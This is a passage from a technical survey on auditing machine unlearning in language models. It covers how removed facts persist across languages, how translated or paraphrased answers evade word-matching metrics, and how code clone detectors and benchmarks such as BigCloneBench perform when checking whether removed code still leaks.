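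The steps aren't equally important either. If an answer must contain all the information to count as a leak, one with nine of ten steps passes as forgotten. If any content counts, an answer with one trivial step is a leak. Scoring the share of correct steps is no better, because the missing step may be the one that makes the procedure work. In the pump manual, the position of the valve could be the only instruction an outsider wouldn't guess. An answer that gives only the valve position would then be a serious leak, while one that gives every other step might not be a leak.

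## Answers in another language

Most audits ask questions in English and compare the answers with English references. A multilingual model can pass such an audit by answering in Chinese, because the answer then shares no words with the reference. It can also fail every question in English and still answer the same questions correctly when they are asked in Chinese. A better detector would catch Chinese answers to English questions, but only questions in Chinese would reveal knowledge that the model doesn't show in English.

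### English questions, Chinese answers

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, invented 40 people and gave each a gender, birthday, job, country, religion, education level and hobby. They wrote one question per attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, for a total of 1,400. They trained Qwen2-7B, a multilingual model, until it reproduced nearly every answer word for word. They then made it unlearn some of the people, using only the English questions and answers.

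The table gives the results for GradDiff, and those for plain gradient ascent are almost the same. GPT-4o mini judged the answers and was instructed to accept the right content in any language. The last column is a measure of language mixing, explained below.

| Language of the question | Removed people, exact match | Removed people, judge | Retained people, exact match | Retained people, judge | N-Mix |
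|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 100 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 95.7 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0 |

ROUGE-L was also 0.00 for the removed people in every language except Chinese. The model answered almost everything in Chinese. When asked in Russian what Susan Ashley likes to do, it wrote in Chinese that this person loves kayaking, which is correct.

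The scores for the retained people show that something is wrong with the detector. By those scores, the model seems to have forgotten them too, but according to the judge it kept about 90% of its knowledge of them. An auditor who looked only at the removed people would report perfect forgetting, and one who looked at both groups might conclude that unlearning had badly damaged the model.

To measure the switching, Hwang and colleagues break each answer into overlapping n-grams and have a language-identification program label each one. If $S_n$ is the set of n-grams of length $n$ in an answer, the score is

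$$\text{N-Mix}(S_n) = \frac{100}{|S_n|} \sum_{s \in S_n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Detect}(s) \neq \text{language of the question}\right]$$

The score is averaged over fragment lengths of 3 to 6 words, because the program that labels each fragment's language was unreliable on shorter ones. Suppose a model answers an English question with "The valve must be closed avant de démarrer la pompe". If the program labels each fragment by the language of most of its words, four of the eight 3-word fragments count as French, and the score at that length is 50.

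N-Mix doesn't measure whether an answer is right. After the same treatment, Llama 3.1 8B answered two English questions about Ashley entirely in Spanish, so N-Mix doesn't distinguish between the two answers. One correctly gave Ashley's birthplace as Mexico, but the other gave Ashley's job as accountant instead of pilot.

### Six answers out of fourteen

Hwang and colleagues don't state how many people they removed, but every exact-match and judge score for the removed people is a multiple of 1/14, and the sample answers name only two of them. Two people with seven questions each would make 14 questions per language, so the 43% in English is almost certainly six answers out of 14. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

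Some of the six may also be guesses. Training on the other 38 people exposes the model to the possible answers, which include two genders, three religions and three levels of education. Picking at random from the possible answers for all seven attributes would get about 20% right, or nearly three answers in 14. A control model that had never been trained on the two people would have shown how much guessing contributes, but the experiment didn't include one.

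The experiment shows convincingly that a change of language can make word matching useless, but it gives only a rough idea of how much removed content survived. If two people were removed, 38 remain, with 266 questions per language. On those questions in English, exact match found nothing and the judge found 90%.

### Why the model changes language

They explain this by a version of the probability shift that produces paraphrases. When unlearning lowers the probability of the English answer, a model that represents English and Chinese similarly can shift the lost probability to the Chinese answer, while a model with little ability in other languages has to shift it to other English words.

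Several results fit this. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, hardly switched languages, with an average N-Mix of 0.27. Llama 3.1, which is multilingual, switched to Spanish for nearly all English questions. When Hwang and colleagues taught Qwen2 about the invented people in English only, its N-Mix after unlearning was close to zero, presumably because it had no memorised Chinese answers to switch to. They also found that the internal representations closest to those of English were Chinese in Qwen2 and Spanish in Llama 3.1, although German was almost as close as Spanish (0.93 versus 0.94).

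The explanation doesn't cover everything in the table. The unlearning data contained no German, Russian or Korean, yet Qwen2 stopped using those languages too. GradDiff trained the model to keep its English answers about the retained people, but those disappeared as well. The answer templates may be partly responsible. Every English answer begins with "This person", so making that opening improbable for two people could make it improbable for everyone. Once the model has begun in Chinese, it will probably finish in Chinese. If the templates do contribute, the switching might be less complete with more varied answers.

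Unlearning in all five languages nearly eliminated the switching. Average N-Mix fell from 79 to 0.40 for Qwen2 and from 22 to 0.49 for Llama 3.1. Word matching becomes usable again, but the low scores don't show that the models forgot anything, because a model that answered every question correctly in the language of the question would also score near zero. Hwang and colleagues report only N-Mix for this experiment. They point out that a developer often can't know which languages a model has memorised someone's data in.

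### Asking in another language

Even when a model answers in the language of the question, it may reveal in one language what it withholds in another. The clearest measurements are in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, which uses TOFU's invented authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned about the authors in all five languages. The researchers then trained it, in one or more languages, to refuse questions about 1% of the authors. The table gives the model's remaining score on those authors, out of 100, as measured by an entailment model.

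| Languages used for unlearning | Asked in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 7 | 92 | 50 | 78 | 43 |
| Chinese | 84 | 10 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| German | 56 | 92 | 11 | 76 | 64 |
| Russian | 82 | 93 | 82 | 12 | 81 |
| Turkish | 63 | 95 | 65 | 86 | 5 |
| English, German and Turkish | 1 | 42 | 1 | 34 | 3 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

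After unlearning in English, an English audit would find almost nothing, while a Chinese audit would find nearly everything. Some of these figures vary by 10 points or more across five repetitions with different removed authors, but that variation is small compared with the gap between 7 and 92.

A shared alphabet seems to help forgetting spread between languages. Unlearning in English affected Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the same script, much more than Russian, which is related to English but uses a different script. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found a similar effect with Hindi written in Latin letters. When they applied their own method to Llama 3 in English, the model's forget quality (TOFU's p-value) was 0.174 on romanised Hindi and 0.040 on Hindi in its usual script. They count anything above 0.1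 as success.

They tested seven methods, and most failed badly in languages other than the one used for unlearning. When Llama 3 was unlearned in English, NPO's forget quality was 0.03 on English questions and less than a trillionth on Spanish ones. Only their own method, UNLEARN, which removes selected directions from the model's parameters, passed in both languages, with 0.257 in English and 0.197 in Spanish. They also conclude that forgetting transfers better from English to other languages than from other languages to English. For Spanish the difference is tiny, since unlearning in Spanish scored 0.182 on English questions, compared with 0.197 in the other direction.

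Some of the reported damage may be language switching. After GradDiff in English, Llama 3's general usefulness in Spanish fell from 0.59 to 0.05, while the same method applied in Spanish left it at 0.56. The usefulness score is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so a near-zero result on any one pulls the whole score down. Some of TOFU's measures count words shared with the reference answer, and a model that answered Spanish questions in English would score very low on those. Neither of the study's two metrics records the language of the answers, so they can't show whether this happened.

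Auditors also choose the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* includes a model that learned about the authors only in English. Before any unlearning, it scored 11 on German questions when it answered in German, and 61 points higher when the prompt told it to answer in English. The model could retrieve the facts from German questions but couldn't express them well in German. An audit that accepted only German answers to German questions would have detected very little of what the model had learned.

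### The Knowledge Persistence Score

Separate scores for each language don't show whether the same facts survive in several of them. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose a measure that follows each fact across languages. Let $I(l_1)$ be the set of removed facts that the model fails to give when asked in language $l_1$, and let $c_i(l_2)$ be 1 if it gives fact $i$ correctly in language $l_2$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a set of comparison languages $L_2$, the Knowledge Persistence Score is

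$$\text{KPS}(l_1) = \frac{1}{|L_2|} \sum_{l_2 \in L_2} \frac{1}{|I(l_1)|} \sum_{i \in I(l_1)} c_i(l_2)$$

If the model fails on 100 facts in English but gives 20 of them in Russian and 10 in Tamil, the score for English is 0.15.

The dataset has 19 questions about each of 200 invented people, translated into nine other languages. Llama 3.1 8B learned and then unlearned the facts in eight languages, and Afrikaans and Spanish were used only for testing. The table below shows the scores after NPO, and its first three columns include the other seven training languages for comparison.

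| Language in which the fact seems forgotten | 1% of facts removed | 3% removed | 5% removed | 5% removed, tested in Afrikaans and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Chinese | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Tamil | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Average of all eight | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Even unlearning in every language the model was taught in can leave facts accessible in some of them. If the model fails to answer a question in English, that is the best sign that the fact is gone in other languages, while failure in Tamil is one of the weakest. But the model may never have learned some facts well in Tamil. The score doesn't compare the model's answers with those it gave before unlearning, so if the model never knew a fact in Tamil but still gives it in English, the score counts that fact as having survived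 removal.

The average also doesn't show how many facts an outsider could recover. With seven comparison languages, a score of 0.17 could mean that 17% of the facts survive in all seven, or that every fact survives in at least one, since every fact surviving in exactly one language would already give a score of 0.14. For a privacy request, recovery in one language is enough for a leak, so a worst-case score across languages would measure the exposure directly.

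### When forgetting spreads too far

In some settings, forgetting spreads to almost every language. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, built a benchmark with two goals. The first is for unlearning in a single language to remove a fact in all ten languages tested. The second is to remove the fact in one language while keeping it available in the other nine. They describe the second goal as a stress test of control, since it doesn't correspond to deleting data.

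The benchmark pairs each target fact with a similar fact from a neighbouring topic, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton. Llama 3.1 8B learned the facts in all ten languages, and six methods then removed the target facts using one language at a time. The table gives exact-match percentages for the goal of forgetting them in every language. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Model | Removed facts, language of unlearning | Removed facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, language of unlearning | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
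|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| GradDiff | 2.0 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| NPO | 0.6 | 3.3 | 68.4 | 28.3 |
| SimNPO | 3.1 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 32.4 |
| Retrained without the removed facts | 7.4 | 7.4 | 70.1 | 70.1 |

In the languages not used for unlearning, all six methods averaged lower scores than Shao and colleagues' retrained control model on exact match, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity. This suggests that the methods lowered scores too far on average. Shao and colleagues instead conclude that forgetting across languages is incomplete, because scores are higher in those languages than in the language of unlearning. Some individual leaks were large despite the low averages. The ROUGE-L score on English questions was still 0.52 after GradDiff in Bengali, for example, but only 0.01 on Bengali questions after GradDiff in English.

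No method came close to confining forgetting to one language. When the goal was to forget in only one language, NPO also lowered exact match in the other languages, from 76% to 5%.

Unlearning in English left 92 points in Chinese in one study, while unlearning in one language removed almost everything in this one, probably because the methods in this study damaged the model more. In its runs aimed at forgetting everywhere, accuracy on a general reading test in the ten languages fell from 81% to between 53% and 72%. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, with the model taught in five languages, unlearning in any one language lowered scores on the retained authors by at most five points. The two studies also used different methods, amounts of removed material and detectors, so greater damage is only a likely explanation.

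Shao and colleagues also tested whether rewording the question or changing the answer language brings removed facts back. Each fact had three reworded questions in every language, none used in training. Across methods and settings, rewording changed the average ROUGE-L score on removed facts by between −3.7 and +1.6 points. Telling the model to answer in a different language from the question lowered the average from 0.066 to 0.024.

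This is evidence against the idea that translation always defeats unlearning, but the figures are averages, so they can't rule out that a fact resurfaces in one particular wording. They also rely on ROUGE-L, which failed when Qwen2 switched to Chinese. However, the embedding scores make hidden translations less likely. Similarity to the removed answers in other languages was between 0.34 and 0.55 across the six methods, compared with 0.57 for the retrained model. Many correct answers in an unexpected language would probably have raised the similarity.

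The result is also compatible with the 61-point gain from asking in German and requesting an answer in English. The model in that test had learned about the authors only in English, so the instruction moved it towards the language in which it knew the facts. Shao and colleagues' model had learned every fact in all ten languages, so an instruction to switch languages only made the task harder.

### Reversing the suppression

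*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* also tests whether the facts are still inside the model. It compares hidden states before and after unlearning and finds little change in the early and middle layers. Most of the change is in the later layers, which turn meaning into words of a particular language. This suggests that unlearning added a general signal to withhold answers.

To isolate that signal, they took a copy of the original model and made it unlearn a different group of authors. The average difference between the two models' hidden states on English questions gave a direction $g$ for each layer, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted a multiple of this direction from the hidden state $h$ of the model under test, in a few neighbouring layers, while it answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten:

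$$h' = h - \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, g$$

This restored about half of the lost English score in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma2-9B. It also restored part of the score in the other languages, though the direction came only from English questions. Random directions of the same size had much less effect.

Unlike some other recovery tests, this one can hardly have supplied the missing facts itself, because the direction came from other authors. The researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ and the number of layers by checking results on the removed authors, but two numbers can't contain many facts. They intended this as a worst-case estimate, and typical recovery would be lower.

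The main experiments used unlearning that trains the model to refuse, which is perhaps the easiest kind to reverse. The researchers saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO. This requires access to the model's internal states, so someone who can only send questions to a chatbot couldn't do it. It matters most for models whose parameters are public, and for a developer who wants to know whether content is gone or suppressed.

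### Detecting a translated answer

Language identification is the check that takes the least work. It can warn an auditor that word matching has stopped working, but it can't show whether an answer leaks anything. It seems to make few errors on ordinary sentences. German answers from several models that weren't switching languages had an N-Mix of about 0.9, which probably means the program mislabels roughly one German fragment in a hundred. It would do worse on very short answers, and a bare date or name may not belong to any one language.

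Word matching can fail even when the question, answer and reference are all in Chinese. In the 2025 experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the ROUGE-L score for Chinese was almost always identical to the exact-match score, while in other languages it was often much higher. This is probably because the scoring program splits text at spaces. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole sentence counts as one word, and changing a single character reduces the score to zero.

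Translating the answer into the language of the reference makes their words comparable, but the answer may still be a paraphrase. A translator might turn "Il faut fermer la vanne avant de démarrer la pompe" into "You have to shut the valve before starting the pump". Compared with the manual's sentence, that has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.50, still well below the 0.80 for the unrelated instruction about checking the oil. The translated answer therefore has to be compared with the reference by meaning. Hwang and colleagues (2026) translated both the answer and the reference into English with a specialised translation model, then asked GPT-4o mini whether they meant the same. They translated the texts first because they expected judging in less common languages to be ambiguous.

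Translation and judging each add errors. If translation preserves the crucial detail 95% of the time and the judge recognises it 95% of the time, the combined sensitivity is about 90%. Translation errors also distort the Knowledge Persistence Score. If the translator garbles a correct Tamil answer, the fact counts as forgotten in Tamil, and a correct English answer then makes it appear to have survived in another language.

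Translating a question can change which answers are reasonable, too. Shao and colleagues give the example of a translator turning "which city" into "where", so that a country or a venue would also be a reasonable answer. They had a model translate every question back into English without seeing the original, then compared the two English versions.

Multilingual embeddings can compare texts directly across languages, and in experiments by Yang and colleagues they caught most of the Chinese translations that an English model missed. Choosing a threshold is again difficult, because Shao and colleagues found that the correct answers to two different but matched facts have a similarity of about 0.5. On the removed facts, the model scored 0.87 before unlearning and the retrained model scored 0.57, so the useful range is much narrower than 0 to 1. The gibberish from gradient ascent scored about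 0.33, lower than a fluent wrong answer. An auditor therefore needs a control model to interpret these scores.

Entailment models and judges have the best measured results. For *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, four people checked 50 answers in each language. They were native speakers of the languages they checked, except for English, which a fluent speaker checked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each detector agreed with them.

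| Detector | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 66 | 62 | 68 | – | – |
| Multilingual entailment model | 88 | 93 | 87 | 85 | 92 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 96 | 94 | 94 | – | – |

With 50 answers, one disagreement changes the figure by two points, so the judge's results in the three languages are effectively the same. The figures don't separate misses from false alarms. They also appear to come from comparing answers with references in the same language, which is easier than comparing a Chinese answer with an English reference. The multilingual version of PAWS, which Michail and colleagues used to test paraphrase detectors, has the same limitation, since both sentences in each pair are in the same language.

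That study's entailment score also averages the two directions of entailment, so an answer that reveals the whole fact and adds a detail can receive only about half the maximum score.

In a 2025 study, Hwang and colleagues gave their judge the same sentence in two languages and asked whether the content matched. It rarely missed a match, but this test doesn't measure false alarms. The best evidence on those comes from Llama 2, which kept answering in the language of the question. The reference answers follow fixed templates, so exact match shows fairly reliably which answers were correct. For questions about the removed people, the judge's score equalled exact match in four languages and differed by one question in English. ROUGE-L scores for the same answers were about 0.9 in every language except Chinese, again because wrong answers that follow the right template score highly.

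Shao and colleagues left the judge out of their main comparison because it might be stricter in some languages than in others, which would look like a difference in forgetting. Their benchmark includes Swahili and Bengali, and the 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues includes Tamil and Albanian. High agreement in English, Chinese and German gives little assurance about those four languages. An auditor testing in them would need native speakers to label a sample of answers in each one, including some where the question was in a different language.

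## Rewritten computer code

The removed content can also be a program, such as a file that its owner never licensed for training, a company's private algorithm, or a routine with a known security hole. Programs are easy to disguise because anyone can change every name in one, restructure it or translate it into another programming language without changing what it does. But an auditor can run code, unlike prose, and look at the output.

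### Four types of clone

Software engineers call two pieces of code that are alike in text or in function *clones*, and they have long searched for them, partly because a bug in one copy is probably in the others too. They usually distinguish four types. The function below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. (Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the loop ends at *n*.)

```
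# Original
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s

# Type 1: different layout and comments
def total(n):
    s = 0        # running total

    for i in range(1, n+1):
        s = s+i
    return s

# Type 2: different names
def add_up(limit):
    result = 0
    for k in range(1, limit + 1):
        result = result + k
    return result

# Type 3: added and changed statements
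def total(n):
    if n < 1:
        return 0
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s += i
    return s

# Type 4: same job, different method
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Type 4 clones are also called semantic clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) point out in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* that the boundary between Types 3 and 4 is vague because the common definitions of Type 3 don't limit how many statements may change.

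Only Type 4 is defined by what the code does. Type 2 clones may differ in their names and literal values (numbers and text written into the code), so a copy that starts adding at 5 instead of 1 is still a Type 2 clone even though it gives wrong answers.

### Matching tokens and syntax trees

Word matching fails on code much as it does on prose. The table gives BLEU scores against the original, with each name, number and symbol counted as one token and comments ignored. The last row is a faulty version whose loop uses `range(1, n)` and so stops one number too early.

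| Version | Adds 1 to *n*? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Type 2 | Yes | 0.29 |
| Type 3 | Yes | 0.64 |
| Type 4 | Yes | 0.23 |
| Stops one number early | No | 0.87 |

Changing only four names in the program removes most of its score. The faulty version scores higher than every correct version except the Type 1 copy.

Token matchers built for clone detection avoid the first problem by discarding comments and layout, then replacing every name with one placeholder and every literal with another. This makes Type 1 and Type 2 clones identical to the original, and a matcher that tolerates a few differences will also find many Type 3 clones. But it also makes the copy that starts at 5 identical to the original. If the secret is a number, such as a rate in a pricing formula, the auditor should leave the literals unchanged.

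Tree matchers parse the program into a syntax tree, in which each operation sits above the parts it applies to, and compare whole branches. This helps when someone has pasted a copied block into a longer program. Tree matchers still can't match the Type 4 version, whose tree has a multiplication and a division where the original has a loop. They also need code that parses, and Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* that models often write code with broken syntax after unlearning.

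Detecting Type 4 clones requires either a neural detector trained on code pairs labelled by people or programs, or a general language model prompted with the two pieces of code and a definition of a clone. Both can in principle catch all four types, but neither guarantees correct results.

### Running both programs

No detector can be right about every pair, because no program can decide in general whether two others do the same job. For any program *P*, we can write a function that first runs *P*, ignores its output, and then adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. This function does the same job as the original exactly when *P* eventually stops. A checker that worked on every pair could therefore be used to decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.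 We can still settle particular pairs, and school algebra proves that the formula and the loop agree whenever *n* is zero or more.

The practical substitute is to run both programs on the same inputs. If neither program uses randomness, a single different output proves that they differ. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because the programs may still differ on untested inputs. The loop and the formula agree at 0, 1, 10 and a million, but at −2 the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 1. Translation adds further differences. In C, with ordinary 32-bit integers, the formula first exceeds the largest allowed number at *n* = 46,341 and the loop at *n* = 65,536. An auditor has to decide which inputs matter before calling either program a copy of the other.

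If two programs disagree on a share *d* of inputs, the chance that *k* random tests all miss the difference is

$$(1-d)^k$$

If the programs agree on all 300 tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 1% of inputs. That is little help if the important part of the code is a special case that applies to one input in a million.

Tests can also catch errors that readers overlook. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul at first accepted two palindrome checkers as clones, and noticed a logical error in the pair only after a language model's answer differed from theirs.

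Testing has two further limits in an unlearning audit. First, the code has to run, but a model's answer may begin halfway through a function or depend on files the auditor doesn't have. The auditor also needs an isolated computer, since unknown code may do damage. Second, a model may write code that behaves like the original without having memorised it. Almost any code model, including a control model, can write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. Passing the tests is good evidence of a leak only when the code's task is unusual, such as applying one company's private pricing rule.

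### Functions missing from the training data

An owner could ask for the removal of any program, and the detector probably won't have been trained on clones of it. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual training sets cover between 10 and 104 tasks, such as copying a file or computing Fibonacci numbers. These sets are unlikely to cover a company's billing code. Yet all nine leading detectors the paper reviewed had been tested on tasks that also appeared in training.

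They retested three of these detectors. CodeBERT reads the text of both snippets, ASTNN reads pieces of their syntax trees, and CodeGrid arranges the tokens in a grid, which it processes like an image. In one test, they trained the detectors on code for 22 jobs from BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java code, and tested them on code for the 23rd, repeating this for every job. In the others, they trained on BigCloneBench and tested on pairs of Stack Overflow answers to the same question, or did the reverse. The table gives F1 scores.

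| Detector | Jobs seen in training | One job held out | Tested on Stack Overflow | Tested on BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 | 65.2 | 42.7 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

Kitsios and colleagues report an average fall of 31% and a maximum of 48%, both in percentage points. The average matches the table, but the largest fall there is 51 points, for ASTNN. CodeBERT did best on unseen jobs, averaging 71.5.

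Even that score overstates how well the detectors performed, because half of the test pairs were clones, and a detector that labelled every pair a clone would get an F1 of 66.7. In the last two columns, accuracy was between 48.7% and 52.1%, about the same as random guessing.

The study also tests three language models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt included one example of a clone pair and one of a non-clone pair. When the examples involved a different job from the pair under test, F1 fell by 3 points on average and 5 at most, to between 59 and 68. This is a much weaker test of unseen jobs, because the models had probably read code for many of these jobs during their original training, as Kitsios and colleagues acknowledge. The models also missed between a third and a half of the clones.

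Contrastive learning improved the specialised detectors. It trains a model to place clones close together in embedding space and other pairs at least a distance *m* apart. For a pair at distance *d*, with *y* = 1 for clones and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$y\,d^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\, m-d)^2$$

This raised CodeBERT's F1 on the Stack Overflow pairs from 65.7 to 84.1, and the average gain across all the detectors and tests was 9 points. For the language models, the researchers instead chose a clone pair and a non-clone pair that shared one snippet, to highlight the difference. That added 3 points on average, and the best score was 69.

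### What is wrong with BigCloneBench

Many of BigCloneBench's labels are wrong, which may explain some of these low scores. Human judges decided whether individual Java functions did a given job anywhere in their code. A program then paired every accepted function with every other one for that job and labelled all the pairs as clones. For "copies a file", 3,090 functions produced 4,772,505 pairs, and nobody checked them. A function that copies a file to a folder therefore counts as a clone of one that connects to a server, uploads a file and disconnects.

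Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from the category with the least shared text, which holds 95% of the supposed clones and is the usual source of Type 4 examples. They counted a pair as a clone only if both functions had the same main purpose. By that standard, they estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in the category are not clones. The estimate falls to 84.4% if every pair they first disagreed on is counted as a clone.

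Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul identified 128 papers, out of 179 that used BigCloneBench, whose results the wrong labels could affect. ASTNN's published F1 on this category was 93.7, and 99.8% of the pairs it flagged had the label "clone". If 93.3% of those labels are wrong and the detector's answers stay the same, its F1 drops to 12.4. That figure is only illustrative, because a detector trained on correct labels would give different answers. But high published scores are not evidence that a detector recognises what code does, since calling every pair in the full collection a clone gives an F1 of 98.4. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also cite earlier work in which a simple model did well on BigCloneBench just by matching names, which are the easiest thing to change in a copied program.

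An audit might reasonably use a looser standard than theirs. If a model writes the removed routine inside a longer program, it has leaked the routine, whatever the program's main purpose. BigCloneBench doesn't reliably meet that standard either. Two functions can share one small step without either containing the other, and both reviewers found that 219 of the 779 functions in the sample didn't do the named job at all. For example, one function labelled as transposing a matrix generates a random graph instead.

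Detectors do much better on cleaner collections, at least when the non-clones are easy to recognise. Kitsios and colleagues repeated their experiments with student solutions to 104 programming exercises in C, where two programs are clones if they solve the same exercise. The language models' F1 rose to between 95 and 99. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that embeddings separated clones from other pairs almost perfectly on six other collections, scoring 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.75 on BigCloneBench, where 0.5 is chance. But programs for different exercises rarely resemble each other as closely as the correct and faulty versions of `total`, so these results are weak evidence of how well detectors handle near misses. Bad labels also don't fully explain the specialised detectors' low scores. None of the three original versions scored above 23.1 when trained on Stack Overflow answers and tested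 on the student programs.

### How language models misjudge clones

Prompted language models mostly err by rejecting real clones, much as judges of ordinary text are often too strict. Chen, Jiang and Ahmed (2025), in *From Bias To Improved Prompts*, tested models that are now old. In their first comparison, Google's PaLM made almost no false alarms but missed 12% to 29% of the clones. GPT-3.5 missed 68% of clone pairs with one program in Java and the other in Python, and 83% when the code included comments.

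They sorted PaLM's errors into eight kinds:

- accepting only identical code as a clone
- treating reordered or equivalent operations as different
- treating renamed variables, or variables set up in another order, as different
- treating a change of data structure, such as a set in place of a list, as a change of function
- failing to match functions with different names that do the same thing
- being misled by the subject, as when one program searches a pack of cards and another a list of numbers
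- misunderstanding the code itself
- rejecting a slightly different approach to the same task

In one pair, PaLM treated `(x-r) < 0` and `0 > a-c` as different tests, although *a* and *c* had the same roles as *x* and *r*. Function names were the most common problem, appearing in 65% of errors on average. The percentages are rough because the researchers got them by telling the model it had been wrong, asking it why, and having a program group the explanations by topic. A model's explanation after the fact may not give the real cause, and on one dataset the program found only three topics for all eight kinds.

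Adding a short instruction about each kind of error to the prompt raised F1 by up to 10.81%. An auditor can add similar instructions, but should first decide which of these cases count as errors for the audit. For example, someone who wants a card game removed may not care about a program that searches a list of numbers.

### A Type 4 detector from 2026

Newer language models show the same tendency. In *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*, Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with roughly 10 to 20 billion parameters. On the GPTCloneBench collection, at least 98% of the pairs each model flagged were clones. But DeepSeek-R1, the best of the three, found only 82% of the clones in C# and 56% of those in C. Much larger models might do better, but none of these studies tested the strongest ones available in late 2026.

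Their own detector, LWVIC4Code, starts from CodeBERT and trains only on clone pairs. Contrastive learning also needs non-clones, which are hard to choose well, because a detector can tell random pairs apart by superficial clues. Training on clones alone has an obvious risk, that the model will give every program the same embedding. The loss therefore has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \nu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}}$$

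The first term of the loss pulls the embeddings of clones together. The second keeps each number in the embedding varied across programs, and the third discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. LWVIC4Code applies this loss at every layer of the network, with more weight on the later layers. The table gives F1 scores, including those on Kamino, a separate collection of Python clones.

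| Test pairs | Contrastive CodeBERT | LWVIC4Code | Same loss, last layer only | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 89.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 |
| Java | 80.4 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 87.9 |
| Python | 77.7 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 77.8 |
| C | 57.0 | 86.6 | 92.8 | 71.5 |
| Kamino | 87.3 | 92.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 |

The new detector clearly beats the contrastive one. A simpler version that uses only the last layer did better than the full version in every row, so the layer-by-layer design isn't the reason for the improvement. Marchezan and colleagues argue that the full version holds up better over a range of thresholds.

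The labels should be more reliable than BigCloneBench's, because the checks on both collections included running tests on the code. The scores are still optimistic for an auditor, because Marchezan and colleagues chose the best threshold for each detector and language, which requires labelled answers. The best value for LWVIC4Code ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Unlike Kitsios and colleagues, they also didn't hold out whole jobs. In a harder test, they trained the detector only on Kamino's Python code and applied it to other languages. F1 peaked at 92.5 for C#, above 80 for Java and slightly above 70 for C.

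Even there, both programs in each pair were in the same language. An audit for translated code has to compare programs in different languages, such as a Python original and an answer in C. More relevant evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' search-and-judge method, which missed about 5% of C translations.

### What code-unlearning studies measure

Jiang, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark with three tasks. For copyrighted code, they give the model the first half of each of 100 files and use BLEU to compare its continuation with the second half. For insecure code, they average a BLEU score with the result from a program that scans for known security flaws. For outdated library functions, they use exact match, which is reasonable because the function's name is the content to be removed.

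Jiang and colleagues defend using BLEU for copyrighted files by arguing that copyright protects expression, not ideas. That justifies ignoring the Type 4 version of `total`, but it is a poor reason to give a copy with new variable names a score of 0.29, because renaming leaves most of the expression intact.

Their unlearning method, PROD, makes this gap more worrying. At each position it sets the target probability of the original token *t* to zero and shares the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion:

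$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)}{1 - p(t)} \qquad (w \neq t)$$

It then drops the least likely tokens and trains the model towards the resulting distribution. This is the proportional sharing from the pump example, where the model still gave the instruction two times out of three. If the model's second choice for a variable called `total` is `result`, PROD trains it to write `result`. The model could then write the rest of the function with only that name changed, and BLEU would count most of that as forgetting. PROD's continuations had a BLEU score of only about 0.05 even when the researchers supplied the start of the removed code, but the score can't show how often the model rewrote the code instead of forgetting it.

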